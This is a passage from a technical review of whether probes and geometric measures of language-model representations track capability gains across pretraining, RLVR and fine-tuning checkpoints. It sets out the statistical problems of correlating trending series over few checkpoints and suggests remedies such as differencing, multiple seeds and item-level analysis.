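Even here, the internal measure did not follow ability closely. The share of responses that convincingly portrayed the requested character generally rose during pretraining, but directions from checkpoints where that share was low could change the text as much as directions from later checkpoints did.

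Sparse checkpoints are also a problem because some abilities in these model families do not improve steadily. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 and Apertus checkpoints on problems with a misleading pattern. In one test, the worked examples are simple additions and subtractions whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

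Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable over the same period. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the model gave to right and wrong answers, so the scoring rule did not cause them. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity, but they infer this from its answers and did not measure the mechanisms.

The three pretraining checkpoints in the OLMo mean-shift study are about 2.9 trillion tokens apart. If the smaller model goes through similar swings, dozens could occur between neighbouring checkpoints without appearing in its MMLU accuracy or mean-shift ratio.

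## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning: scores and internal measures compared

After pretraining, developers train a model further in a shorter stage called post-training, which commonly has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers to maths or coding problems, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more probable.

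RLVR can raise scores on reasoning tests considerably. According to a popular explanation called sharpening, the model could already sometimes solve the test problems, and RLVR only makes its good solutions more frequent. If so, scores could rise while the model's representations of the problems stay much the same.

### Pass@1 and pass@256

Researchers test the sharpening idea with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts include a correct answer is

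1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts (pass@k) is 15% for 16 attempts and 92% for 256. If training lowers the single-attempt chance to 0.1%, pass@1 on that problem drops by less than one percentage point, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%. At large k, the score therefore depends heavily on problems that the model rarely solves.

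RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains this by treating the model as a mixture of strategies, with the same mixture used on every problem. Suppose there are two problems. Strategy A solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second, while strategy B never solves the first and solves the second 40% of the time. A model that uses both strategies equally often has an average pass@1 of 30% and an average pass@256 of almost 100%. If training shifts all the weight to A, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 falls to 50%. In the paper's simplified setting, once strategies specialise in this way, every update that raises pass@1 provably makes the model worse at some problem.

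### Planted errors in OLMo 2 1B

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal change during RLVR. They studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B Instruct, from step 200 to step 2,600, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Pass@1 rose from 0.580 to 0.613. Pass@256, which they measured at five checkpoints, rose from 0.945 to 0.969.

To examine the model's representations, they took solutions it had got right and introduced an error in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an arithmetic operator or changing the scale of a result. They then let the model write the rest. For example, if a solution computes 4 × 6 = 24 and then 24 − 5 = 19, they might alter the multiplication. They trained linear probes to distinguish the hidden states in altered solutions from those in the originals. The main probe used the layer 11 hidden state at a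 number in a later step that depended on the altered one.

The probe's AUROC for errors in a number stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints. The range was slightly narrower for the other two types of error. Bangera and Gupta report no drift when they regress AUROC on the training step. As a check on the method, they trained another probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not its representation of arithmetic errors.

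### How much a flat probe can show

Capability improved only slightly, so an internal measure had little change to track. On the pass@256 test, the number of problems solved rose from 121 to 124 out of 128. On a separate set of 200 problems, accuracy when the model always chose its most probable token rose from 0.625 to 0.660 at step 2,000, then fell to 0.645, a net gain of four problems.

The series also has no checkpoint from before RLVR, so any change in the first 200 steps is missing. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared the four public stages of OLMo 2 7B on a recall task. The model reads several names paired with words, followed by distracting text, and must give the word paired with one of the names. SFT cut the model's errors from 194 to 58 out of 400 and raised the accuracy of a probe for the right word from 0.787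 to 0.953. The model made 49 errors after DPO and 48 after RLVR, and the probe's accuracy levelled off. In this model, the score and the probe's accuracy improved together, but before RLVR began.

The error probes had little room to improve at many layers. In a sweep that used more solutions and covered all the layers at five checkpoints, the average AUROC was about 0.95 or higher from layer 2 to layer 10 and peaked at 0.983. The main probe had more room to improve, but each of its values was uncertain by about ±0.044, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

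Bangera and Gupta fitted new probes at each checkpoint, so a rotation of the hidden states would not change their results. Their data also show that a probe's score can stay nearly flat while the hidden states change. At the final answer, the hidden states changed enough for a probe to separate early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but the error probe at the same position stayed near 0.96, with a spread of only 0.021.

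At the reasoning steps, the linear probe's failure to tell early checkpoints from late ones is better evidence that little changed, because the probe would detect a shift in the average hidden state. It could still miss a change that leaves the average the same. For example, if two groups of hidden states lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) early on and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) later, no straight line separates the early points from the late ones.

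The paper suggests that an error probe trained on the base model should keep working throughout RLVR. Probes refitted at every checkpoint can't test this, but Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a fixed probe on a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. They fitted a recall probe once, before this training, and its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of refitted probes fell to 0.792. In another analysis they found no trend in the refitted probes, so the smaller decline is less certain. The task and model differ from those in the GSM8K study, but the result is a reason to check old probes after reinforcement learning.

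Even if the error probe's results stayed perfectly constant, they would concern only one part of reasoning. A model might improve by understanding the question better or choosing a better sequence of steps, without representing arithmetic errors any differently. The probe may also be detecting surprising text rather than recognition of errors, since a planted error is text that the model was unlikely to write. Planting unusual but correct steps would distinguish the two. A more direct measure of progress would be how often the model still gets the right answer after a planted error. Bangera and Gupta labelled each altered solution by whether the model recovered, but do not report whether the share of recoveries changed.

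Reinforcement learning does make some information easier to decode. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examined 11 checkpoints of a model that acts in simple visual environments such as the puzzle game Sokoban. The accuracy of probes for the state of the environment stayed about the same in the part of the model that processes images but rose in its language-model layers. Probe accuracy in OLMo might also have changed if the probe had targeted other information or another part of the network.

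### Effective rank rises and then falls in Tülu

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li and colleagues, whose pretraining results appear above, also measured effective rank (RankMe) during post-training. In Tülu 3.1 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1, RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR.

They explain the rise under DPO by comparing it with contrastive learning, which trains image models to tell matching pairs of images from mismatched ones. If r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the better and worse responses, the DPO loss for one pair is

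−ln[e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))].

Contrastive learning with a single mismatched example uses a loss of the same form. Earlier studies of image models found that contrastive training increases the number of dimensions in use.

Li and colleagues tested the RLVR model on AMC-23, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, it did better than the DPO model at pass@16, but at pass@256 it did worse than both the DPO model and some earlier RLVR checkpoints. The same fall in RankMe therefore accompanies an improvement or a decline, depending on how many attempts the model gets.

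Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. A single run in which rank and pass@256 both fall is weak support for this. Rank rises during SFT and DPO, so if they are right, pass@256 should rise then too, which would be easy to check. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also connects effective rank with exploration, but it measures the hidden states along a single response. RankMe compares separate passages, so a model's hidden states could vary more within each response while its RankMe falls.

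The two RLVR studies seem to disagree about both the scores and the inside of the model, but they measured different things.

| | Bangera and Gupta | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Tülu 3.1 8B |
| Problems | grade-school mathematics | competition mathematics |
| Earliest point compared | step 200 of RLVR | end of DPO |
| Pass@256 | rises by three problems | falls |
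| Internal measure | refitted probes for planted errors | RankMe |
| Internal result | flat | falls |

The difference in pass@256 may come from the difficulty of the problems. OLMo already solved all but seven of its 128 problems within 256 attempts, and probably solved most of them often. Competition problems are harder, so more of them are likely to have the small success rates that RLVR can reduce to near zero. The internal results are compatible, because a refitted probe can stay accurate while effective rank falls. Computing RankMe on the 13 OLMo checkpoints would show whether both patterns occur in one model.

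### Longer pretraining before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, each separately on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and responses. Checkpoints with longer pretraining had a higher RankMe before fine-tuning. Longer pretraining also lowered the Anthropic-HH versions' loss on new conversations from the same source, but their loss on AlpacaFarm stopped improving or got slightly worse.

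A language model then judged the two versions' answers to the same instructions. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of comparisons when both versions started from an early pretraining checkpoint and 9% when both started from a late one. Its opponent, the AlpacaFarm version, had trained on data much closer to the test and also changed with the checkpoint. The lower win rate therefore means that the gap between the two versions widened, by the judge's ratings, but doesn't establish that the Anthropic-HH version got worse as rank rose.

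Li and colleagues also compared each Anthropic-HH version with the one from the final checkpoint. Versions from late in pretraining won nearly half the time, so they were about as good at chat as the final one. Li and colleagues conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data. The amount of data may matter as well as the content. Anthropic-HH has about 161,000 examples and AlpacaFarm about 17,700, so with the same number of passes through each dataset, the Anthropic-HH versions received about nine times as many updates.

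In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell makes the stronger claim that when large models are fine-tuned, more internal change goes with less change in output. Blackwell fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on four small text datasets, measuring internal change with crosscoders and output change by how much the next-token probabilities changed. In the 70-billion-parameter model, advertising copy caused the most internal change and the least output change, while instruction data caused the least internal change and the most output change. The rank correlation was −0.80, but with only four data points, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

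### Before the answer and while writing it

A reasoning model writes a long solution before it answers, so its hidden states at the end of the question may reveal little about what it can do. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the end of the question separately from the point where the model answers. They compared seven finished Qwen2.5 models, each with 7 billion weights but trained in different ways, and probed the last layer for the right answer to logic puzzles, maths problems and factual questions.

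Probes applied before the models wrote anything improved much less than the models' answers did. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the best model's accuracy was 30 percentage points higher than the base model's, but the best probe gained only 2 points. On true-or-false maths questions, the corresponding gains were 49 points for the models' answers and 11 for the probes.

These figures exaggerate the contrast. On maths questions with two options, the models' accuracy rose by 54 points, so the base model must have scored below 46%, which is worse than guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the gain came from learning to give one. The probe's gain of 11 points is not negligible, because the base model's probe was only 15 points above chance. But one of the seven models had extra pretraining on mathematics, so post-training may not be responsible for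 the whole gain.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models increasingly long portions of their written solutions and refitted the probes. On maths problems and the harder puzzles, the answer became easier to decode as the solution progressed, especially in models that had learned from the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On factual questions, the probes hardly changed. On an easy logic task, the probes were almost perfect from the start and generally got worse.

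The study also tested, on the same items, whether the probe's confidence predicted which questions a model would get right. For one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, confidence before generation barely predicted success on true-or-false maths questions (an AUROC of 0.57), but confidence after the model had written its solution predicted it well (0.90). Some of this increase is unsurprising, because a written solution often contains the answer or comes close to it.

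Zhang and colleagues swapped solutions between models to find out whether the text or the model's weights caused the change. An ordinary chat model's hidden states became about as informative as a reasoning model's when it was given the reasoning model's solutions. A string of dots as long as the chat model's own solution did not help, and neither did reasoning about an unrelated problem. Even the base model's hidden states became more informative when it received DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Post-training had apparently changed what the models wrote much more than how they represented a given text. The internal improvement during generation is therefore at least as much an effect of the output as a cause of it.

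### Making a base model reason

A base model that can already represent the steps of a good solution might also be able to carry them out when prompted at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by altering base models' hidden states.

1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on a reasoning model's solutions, to sort sentences into 5 to 15 categories such as checking a result or backtracking.
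2. For each category, they learned a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.
3. The base model then wrote solutions to new problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determined the category, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's hidden state.

Venhoff and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models' scores that the hybrid recovers, (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base). If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the share is 75%. The share averaged about 76% for four pairs of models in which reinforcement learning had produced the reasoning model, with the vectors active on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. It averaged about 11% for four models fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1.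 The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions adds new ones.

An earlier version of the paper applied the conclusion about existing abilities to reasoning models in general. Limiting it to reinforcement learning is an improvement, but all four reinforcement-learning models come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four fine-tuned models come from another, so something else about the projects may explain the difference. The hybrid shows that a few added directions can bring out much of the skill, but the base model can't identify where to add them without the reasoning model running alongside it.

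Ward, Lin and colleagues found a clearer separation between a representation and its use. In a post on LessWrong, a forum for AI research, they describe using a base model's activations to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding this direction made the related reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model. The direction existed before fine-tuning, but its effect on the output changed. Looking only for new directions would have missed that change.

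### Clusters that blur as an answer goes wrong

Scores can also rise while a model loses the ability to answer some questions. Tian and Long (2026), in *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization*, studied on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a verified solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without having that information. Overall performance improved, but the model later gave wrong answers to some questions it had previously answered correctly.

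For one such question, the model was right at epochs 25 and 50 and wrong at epoch 75. Over the same period, the hidden states along its response changed from clearly separated clusters to blurred ones. Tian and Long report the same pattern in four self-distillation methods and suggest that the clusters correspond to distinct patterns of reasoning, which become entangled as the reasoning gets less coherent.

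But the model wrote a new response at each checkpoint, so the clusters may have changed because the text did. Giving every checkpoint the same response would keep the text constant. Individual answers are also unreliable because they vary by chance. A model that solves a question 70% of the time will be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next in 21% of cases, even if it has not changed.

Tian and Long went on to intervene during training. Let H contain the student's hidden states, one row per token, and let H_ref contain those of a reference model. They derived a penalty based on

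‖HHᵀ − H_ref H_refᵀ‖,

which compares the two models' tables of dot products between tokens and so ignores rotations. Across several methods and benchmarks, the penalty generally reduced the number of answers that went from right to wrong while preserving most of the overall gains.

This is better evidence of a causal link than the pictures of clusters, but the penalty may work just by keeping the student close to an earlier version of itself. A fair control would limit changes in the student's output probabilities to a similar degree without constraining the geometry of its representations. If just as many answers stayed correct under that control, there would be no reason to think the clusters had protected them.

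## What a correlation over a few checkpoints can show

Several of the comparisons above rest on one training run and a few checkpoints. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad had seven checkpoints for OLMo 3 and eleven for Apertus, and Bangera and Gupta had thirteen. The obvious way to summarise such a series is to correlate the internal measure with the score. With so few points, the correlation would be imprecise even if the checkpoints were independent, and checkpoints from one run are far from independent.

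### If the points were independent

Suppose that each point is an independent observation and the values are roughly normally distributed. A correlation of r over n points then gives

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)),

and the p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero when the two quantities are unrelated. The table shows how large r must be, in either direction, for p to fall below 0.05. The last column gives the 95% interval for the true correlation when the observed one is 0.8.

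| Independent points | r needed for p < 0.05 | 95% interval around r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.94 |

So a correlation of 0.8 over seven points is statistically significant, but the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to nearly 1. Small samples can also miss real correlations. If the true correlation is 0.5, a test on 13 independent points fails to detect it about 60% of the time, and a test on seven fails about 80% of the time.

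The number of points limits how small a rank correlation's p-value can be. Four points can be ranked in 24 orders, so even perfect agreement or perfect disagreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Blackwell's comparison of four fine-tuning datasets therefore could not have been significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the results.

### Two curves that both rise

The rank correlation between any two steadily rising series is exactly 1. Over seven checkpoints, the usual exact test gives this a p-value of 2/5,040, or 0.0004, even if the two series have nothing in common except that both went up. The ordinary correlation is not much better at separating related series from ones that merely both rise. For example, if one quantity grows in a straight line over 13 checkpoints (1, 2, 3 and so on) and the other is its logarithm, which rises quickly and then flattens, their correlation is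 still 0.94.

Two quantities can correlate strongly just because both trend over time. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate in England and Wales. The correlation between 1866 and 1911 was 0.95 because both declined over that period (*On spurious regressions with trending variables*, 2016).

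Unrelated series can appear correlated even without a steady trend, if each value depends on the one before it. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. With 50 values per series, about three quarters of the pairs had a "significant" relation by the standard test. They estimated that the t-statistic would have to exceed about 11, rather than the usual 2, for a relation to count as significant. Model weights resemble a random walk in that each training step adds a change to the existing weights.

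A rough correction uses the lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and the same series shifted by one checkpoint. Call it a for the internal measure and b for the score. For unrelated series that fluctuate around a fixed level, Granger and Newbold quote a formula of Kendall's in which the variance of the observed correlation is about

(1/n) · (1 + ab) / (1 − ab).

For independent points it would be about 1/n. Matching the two gives an effective number of points,

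n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab).

If a and b are both 0.8, then 13 checkpoints count as 13 × 0.36 / 1.64, or roughly 3, independent points. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. The formula also implies that unrelated series of this kind would typically have a correlation of about 0.6, positive or negative.

The same correction makes the correlations between RankMe and SciQ accuracy in Pythia look much less convincing. The strongest was −0.885, apparently over 20 checkpoints. With autocorrelations of 0.8, those 20 would count as about 4.4 independent points, and the significance threshold for four is 0.95. The true autocorrelations may be lower or higher than 0.8, and estimates from a short series tend to be too low. A series with a strong trend also has no fixed level to fluctuate around, so the formula's result is then better treated as a reason for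 caution than as an exact correction.

Saving more checkpoints from the same run may not help, because they still record only one training trajectory. *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner) proves that the correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 in the limit of infinitely many points. In the paper's simulation with 10,000 points per walk, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

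*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) recommends reporting the complexity of each series alongside the correlation, because a close match between two irregular curves is much less likely to occur by chance than a match between two smooth ones. This is another reason to treat a match in timing as better evidence than a match in direction.

### Noise and the choice of what to report

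A benchmark score is an estimate. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Each group in the OLMo 3 and Apertus study has 480 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

That figure overstates the noise in a comparison between checkpoints, because the checkpoints all answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers every score. The noise in the comparison depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose 40 answers go from wrong to right between two checkpoints and 28 go from right to wrong. The gain is 12 questions, with a standard error of √68, or about 8, so chance could easily account for it. Apertus answered 12 more knowledge questions correctly when its training data changed, but average scores don't show how many answers changed in each direction.

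Noise in the scores can also hide a real relation. If the noise has the same variance as the true scores, an internal measure that follows the true scores perfectly will correlate with the measured scores at only about 0.71, which is below the significance threshold for seven checkpoints. Noise hardly matters when scores rise 30 points over a whole pretraining run, but it does matter for RLVR, where the whole gain may be three points.

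Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad computed their error bars from three blocks of questions given to the same checkpoints. They state that these bars measure sensitivity to the choice of examples within one run. The bars therefore do not include variation between training runs, which could be much larger.

A researcher can usually choose among dozens of layers, several internal measures and several benchmarks, which makes it easier to find a strong correlation by chance. With 20 independent correlations over seven points each, and no real relation in any of them, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Half the time, the largest of the 20 will be at least 0.79 in absolute value. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each correlation would have to reach about 0.93. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so 100 layers amount to far fewer than 100 independent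 tests, but nobody knows exactly how many. A researcher can avoid guessing that number by repeating the whole selection on shuffled data, as Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did with their task labels. Shuffling checkpoints would be wrong, though, because it destroys the dependence between checkpoints that makes trending series correlate.

### Testing for no change: the RLVR probes

A flat internal measure raises the opposite problem, since the researcher wants to conclude that nothing changed. For their error probes, Bangera and Gupta give R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line over training steps explains. It was 0.005 when they swapped an operator and 0.345 when they changed the scale of a result. They describe the drift as statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three types of error. But with 13 checkpoints, an R² of 0.345 gives

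t = √(0.345 × 11 / 0.655) ≈ 2.4,

and a p-value of about 0.035. By the usual standard this is a significant trend.

The regression is weak evidence that RLVR changed how the model represents errors. If the three types of error were independent, at least one p-value this low would turn up by chance about 10% of the time. The p-value calculation also assumes that deviations from the line at neighbouring checkpoints are unrelated. R² has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the errors became easier or harder to detect. Still, the regression doesn't justify saying outright that there was no drift.

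Bangera and Gupta also argue that the spread of AUROC across checkpoints was smaller than the uncertainty of a single value. For altered numbers, the spread was 0.042 and the 95% interval was about ±0.044. But 13 independent values with that much uncertainty would normally have a spread of about 0.075. The smaller measured spread suggests either that the intervals are too wide or that the checkpoints share much of their error, perhaps because the probes use many of the same problems. In both cases, comparing the spread with the interval could miss a small trend.

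The rule also changed within the paper. In the main analysis, the spread had to be smaller than the half-width of the interval. In the sweep over layers, which used five checkpoints, the limit was twice the half-width, and 16 of 17 layers passed. Only nine would have passed under the original rule, and layer 11, the layer chosen in advance for the main results, would have failed.

A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no change, but they may be just as compatible with a large one, so failing to find a change doesn't show that there was none. For example, if 13 independent checkpoints gave a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from −0.55 to 0.55.

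An equivalence test can directly test a claim that a quantity barely changed. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest change that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. At the 5% level, they do if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within the chosen margin. For the altered scales, the published spread and R² imply a change in AUROC of very roughly 0.02 between the first and last checkpoints, with a 90% interval from about 0.005 to 0.03, assuming independent, normally distributed deviations. The probe would therefore count as unchanged with a margin of 0.05 but not with a margin of 0.02. The claim of near-constancy may well be right, but an equivalence test would have been a better way to defend it.

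Equivalence tests require researchers to justify a margin, and there is no accepted view on how large a difference in AUROC matters. They also need more data. Showing that a correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3 takes at least 32 independent points, even if the observed correlation is exactly zero.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

The simplest way to correct for a shared trend is differencing, or correlating the change in the internal measure between consecutive checkpoints with the change in the score over the same interval. In the example of the straight line and its logarithm, the line grows by the same amount each time, so its changes have no variation to correlate and the 0.94 correlation disappears.

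Granger and Newbold recommend differencing for series with high autocorrelation. They cite a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock from 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R² was 0.99 for the levels but −0.03 for the yearly changes, so the explanatory variables explained none of the variation in the changes. They do not consider differencing a universal cure, however, and suggest fitting both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

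Differencing a short series of checkpoints makes a correlation harder to detect. Seven checkpoints leave six changes, which raises the significance threshold for r from 0.75 to 0.81. Each change contains the noise of two measurements and only a small part of the total gain. In the RLVR run, pass@1 rose by 3.3 points over 12 intervals, or less than 0.3 points per interval, so the changes would be almost entirely noise. Checkpoints are also often unevenly spaced, and a long interval then contributes a large change to both series because it contains more training. Dividing each change by the number of tokens in its interval helps if the rates of change are roughly constant within each interval.

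Differencing can also hide a real relation if an internal change comes one checkpoint before the skill, because the two changes then fall in different intervals. Shifting one series can test for such a delay, but trying several delays is another form of selection. Differencing also does not remove the effect of a cause that acts on both series in the same interval, such as a new data mixture or a drop in the learning rate.

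### More runs

For this purpose, training the same model again from a different random start gives an independent observation. PolyPythias (van der Wal et al.) added 45 runs to Pythia, which now has ten runs at each of five model sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. A test of whether runs with a higher value of some internal measure also score higher therefore has ten observations per size, not 1,540, and r must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

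When all runs share a trend, it is more useful to subtract their average from each run than to analyze the average itself. In PolyPythias, the angle between the directions of successive probes roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, which is the same for every run. Averaging the ten runs smooths that curve but leaves it just as dependent on the schedule. Instead, at each step, one can subtract the ten-run mean from a run's internal measure, do the same for its accuracy, and correlate the remainders. The schedule can't directly produce a correlation between these remainders, because it was identical in all the runs.

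Van der Wal and colleagues also report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes for the probes' scores, their codelength and the angle (all p < 0.001). They conclude that small models are strongly indicative of larger ones, which is fair for the general course of training. But each correlation compares whole trajectories, which share an early rise or a common schedule, so values near 1 would be likely even if a small model gave no information about how a particular large run departs from the usual course.

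Ten runs are also few for a prediction with several inputs. Van der Wal and colleagues predicted final accuracy from the number of checkpoints each run spent in each of five states they had identified. The five counts add up to a fixed total, so only four can vary freely. Four unrelated numbers would explain on average 4/9, or 44%, of the variance among ten runs. The reported R² was 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03 for the four smaller model sizes and 0.99 for the largest, and they treat only the last as predictive. The 0.99 is well above chance, but it depends heavily on two failed runs, and final accuracy varied much less among the eight normal ones.

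Apart from the extra computation, the main drawback of using more seeds is that the timing of internal changes can vary too little between runs. If every run goes through the same change at the same step, nobody can tell whether an earlier change would have meant earlier skill. Van der Wal and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that linking such changes to the formation of circuits may require interventions during training. The 30 small transformers that Howe trained were more informative because the step at which they acquired the copying skill varied by almost 2,000.

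A correlation across independent runs can still come from a common cause if the runs differ in more than their seeds. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, fine-tuned image classifiers in 75 runs and counted how often the separation between classes in their activations changed abruptly. On CIFAR-10, the count had a correlation of −0.84 with final accuracy over 30 runs (p < 10⁻⁸). But the runs used three architectures, so differences in architecture could have affected both the count and the accuracy.

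| Architecture (10 runs each) | Average number of abrupt changes | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.7 | 79.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.7 | 74.0% |

When Jithendrakumar compared only runs with the same architecture, the correlation was +0.04. The result also depends on how one adjusts for architecture. Across 15 runs on another dataset, CIFAR-100, the correlation was −0.69 after adjusting for depth as a number, but −0.26, which was not significant, after treating the three architectures as separate categories. The count varies little within each architecture, so the second adjustment may have removed a real relation along with the false one. Training more runs of each architecture would help settle this, but adding architectures alone would not.

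With enough runs, a researcher can also set some aside for testing. They could use five of the ten PolyPythias seeds to choose a layer, a measure and a delay, fix those choices, and test the relation once on the other five. This keeps the selection from biasing the test, though a correlation across five runs must be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant. The larger open models usually have only one public run each, so the nearest equivalent is to test on another model family. The relation between accuracy and the mean-shift ratio in OLMo 3 would have failed such a test on Apertus, where the ratio moved in the opposite direction.

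### Following individual questions

A single run can provide much more information if researchers analyse individual questions, because averages hide many differences in individual answers. In PolyPythias, two models of the same size that differ only in their seeds agree only moderately on individual answers to science questions (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), although their average accuracy is usually similar. Researchers can therefore test whether changes in representations track changes in answers on the same questions. All the questions go through the same two checkpoints, so a trend that affects them equally cannot create the correlation.

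Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, a study of how adults learn an artificial language. They trained two-layer transformers with about 15 million weights on the same language, which has 13 vocabulary items. One model predicted the next token, another judged whether a phrase was grammatical, and a third did both. The analysis covered 288 phrases and sentences.

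1. They drew 12 checkpoints at random from those before the model's best one.
2. For each pair of checkpoints, they subtracted each item's earlier hidden state at the last token from the later one.
3. They computed the distance between these change vectors for every pair of items, and did the same for the changes in the model's output.
4. They took the rank correlation between the two tables of distances and averaged it over all 66 pairs of checkpoints.
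5. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new draws.

Items whose hidden states changed in similar ways also tended to have outputs that changed in similar ways. This association was positive in every layer of the prediction model and the grammar model, and stronger in the grammar model. It is evidence that changes in representations track changes in outputs on the same items, which most studies of checkpoints don't test.

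The 1,000 repetitions add less information than 1,000 independent samples would. Each model trained for 200 epochs, so the draws of 12 checkpoints overlap heavily, and all of them come from one run. The spread of the results indicates how much the answer depends on the choice of checkpoints, but not what a new run would give. Likewise, the 41,328 pairs formed from 288 items are not independent observations, since every item appears in 287 of them.

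Some items are short noun phrases and others are full sentences, so length or sentence type could make both the hidden states and the outputs of similar items change together. Yang and colleagues controlled for length when they compared the models with brain scans, but they describe no such control for this analysis. The outcome also measures change in the model's output rather than improvement in correctness, so an answer that goes from right to wrong counts as much as the reverse.

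Part of the association in the grammar model probably comes from how the model is built. The standard classifier for this type of model computes its judgement from the hidden state at the last token, which is also where Yang and colleagues measured internal change. The prediction model's output score averages over all the tokens in a sentence, which alone might explain its weaker association.

For their other analyses, Yang and colleagues trained ten versions each of the prediction model and the grammar model from different random starts. Repeating the item-level analysis on all 20 models, with length and sentence type held fixed, would require no new training and would show how much the association varies between runs.

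## What each outcome would mean for interpreting a model

During training, a measure of a model's internal representations may rise with its score on a capability test, change before the score does, stay flat while the score rises, or change while the score stays flat. Even if a study has enough runs and test questions to establish which pattern occurred, the pattern will have more than one explanation, and the explanations lead to different conclusions about the model.

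### A measure as a progress signal

A measure that rises along with the score would help developers monitor training only if it adds information beyond the loss and benchmark scores. Training already computes the loss at every step, and developers can run a benchmark on any checkpoint. To test whether the measure adds anything, one could predict the next checkpoint's score from the current loss and score, then add the measure and check whether the prediction improves on new training runs. The improvement may be small, since among the 108 small models, no geometric measure explained more than an additional 7% of the variance in loss after fine-tuning.

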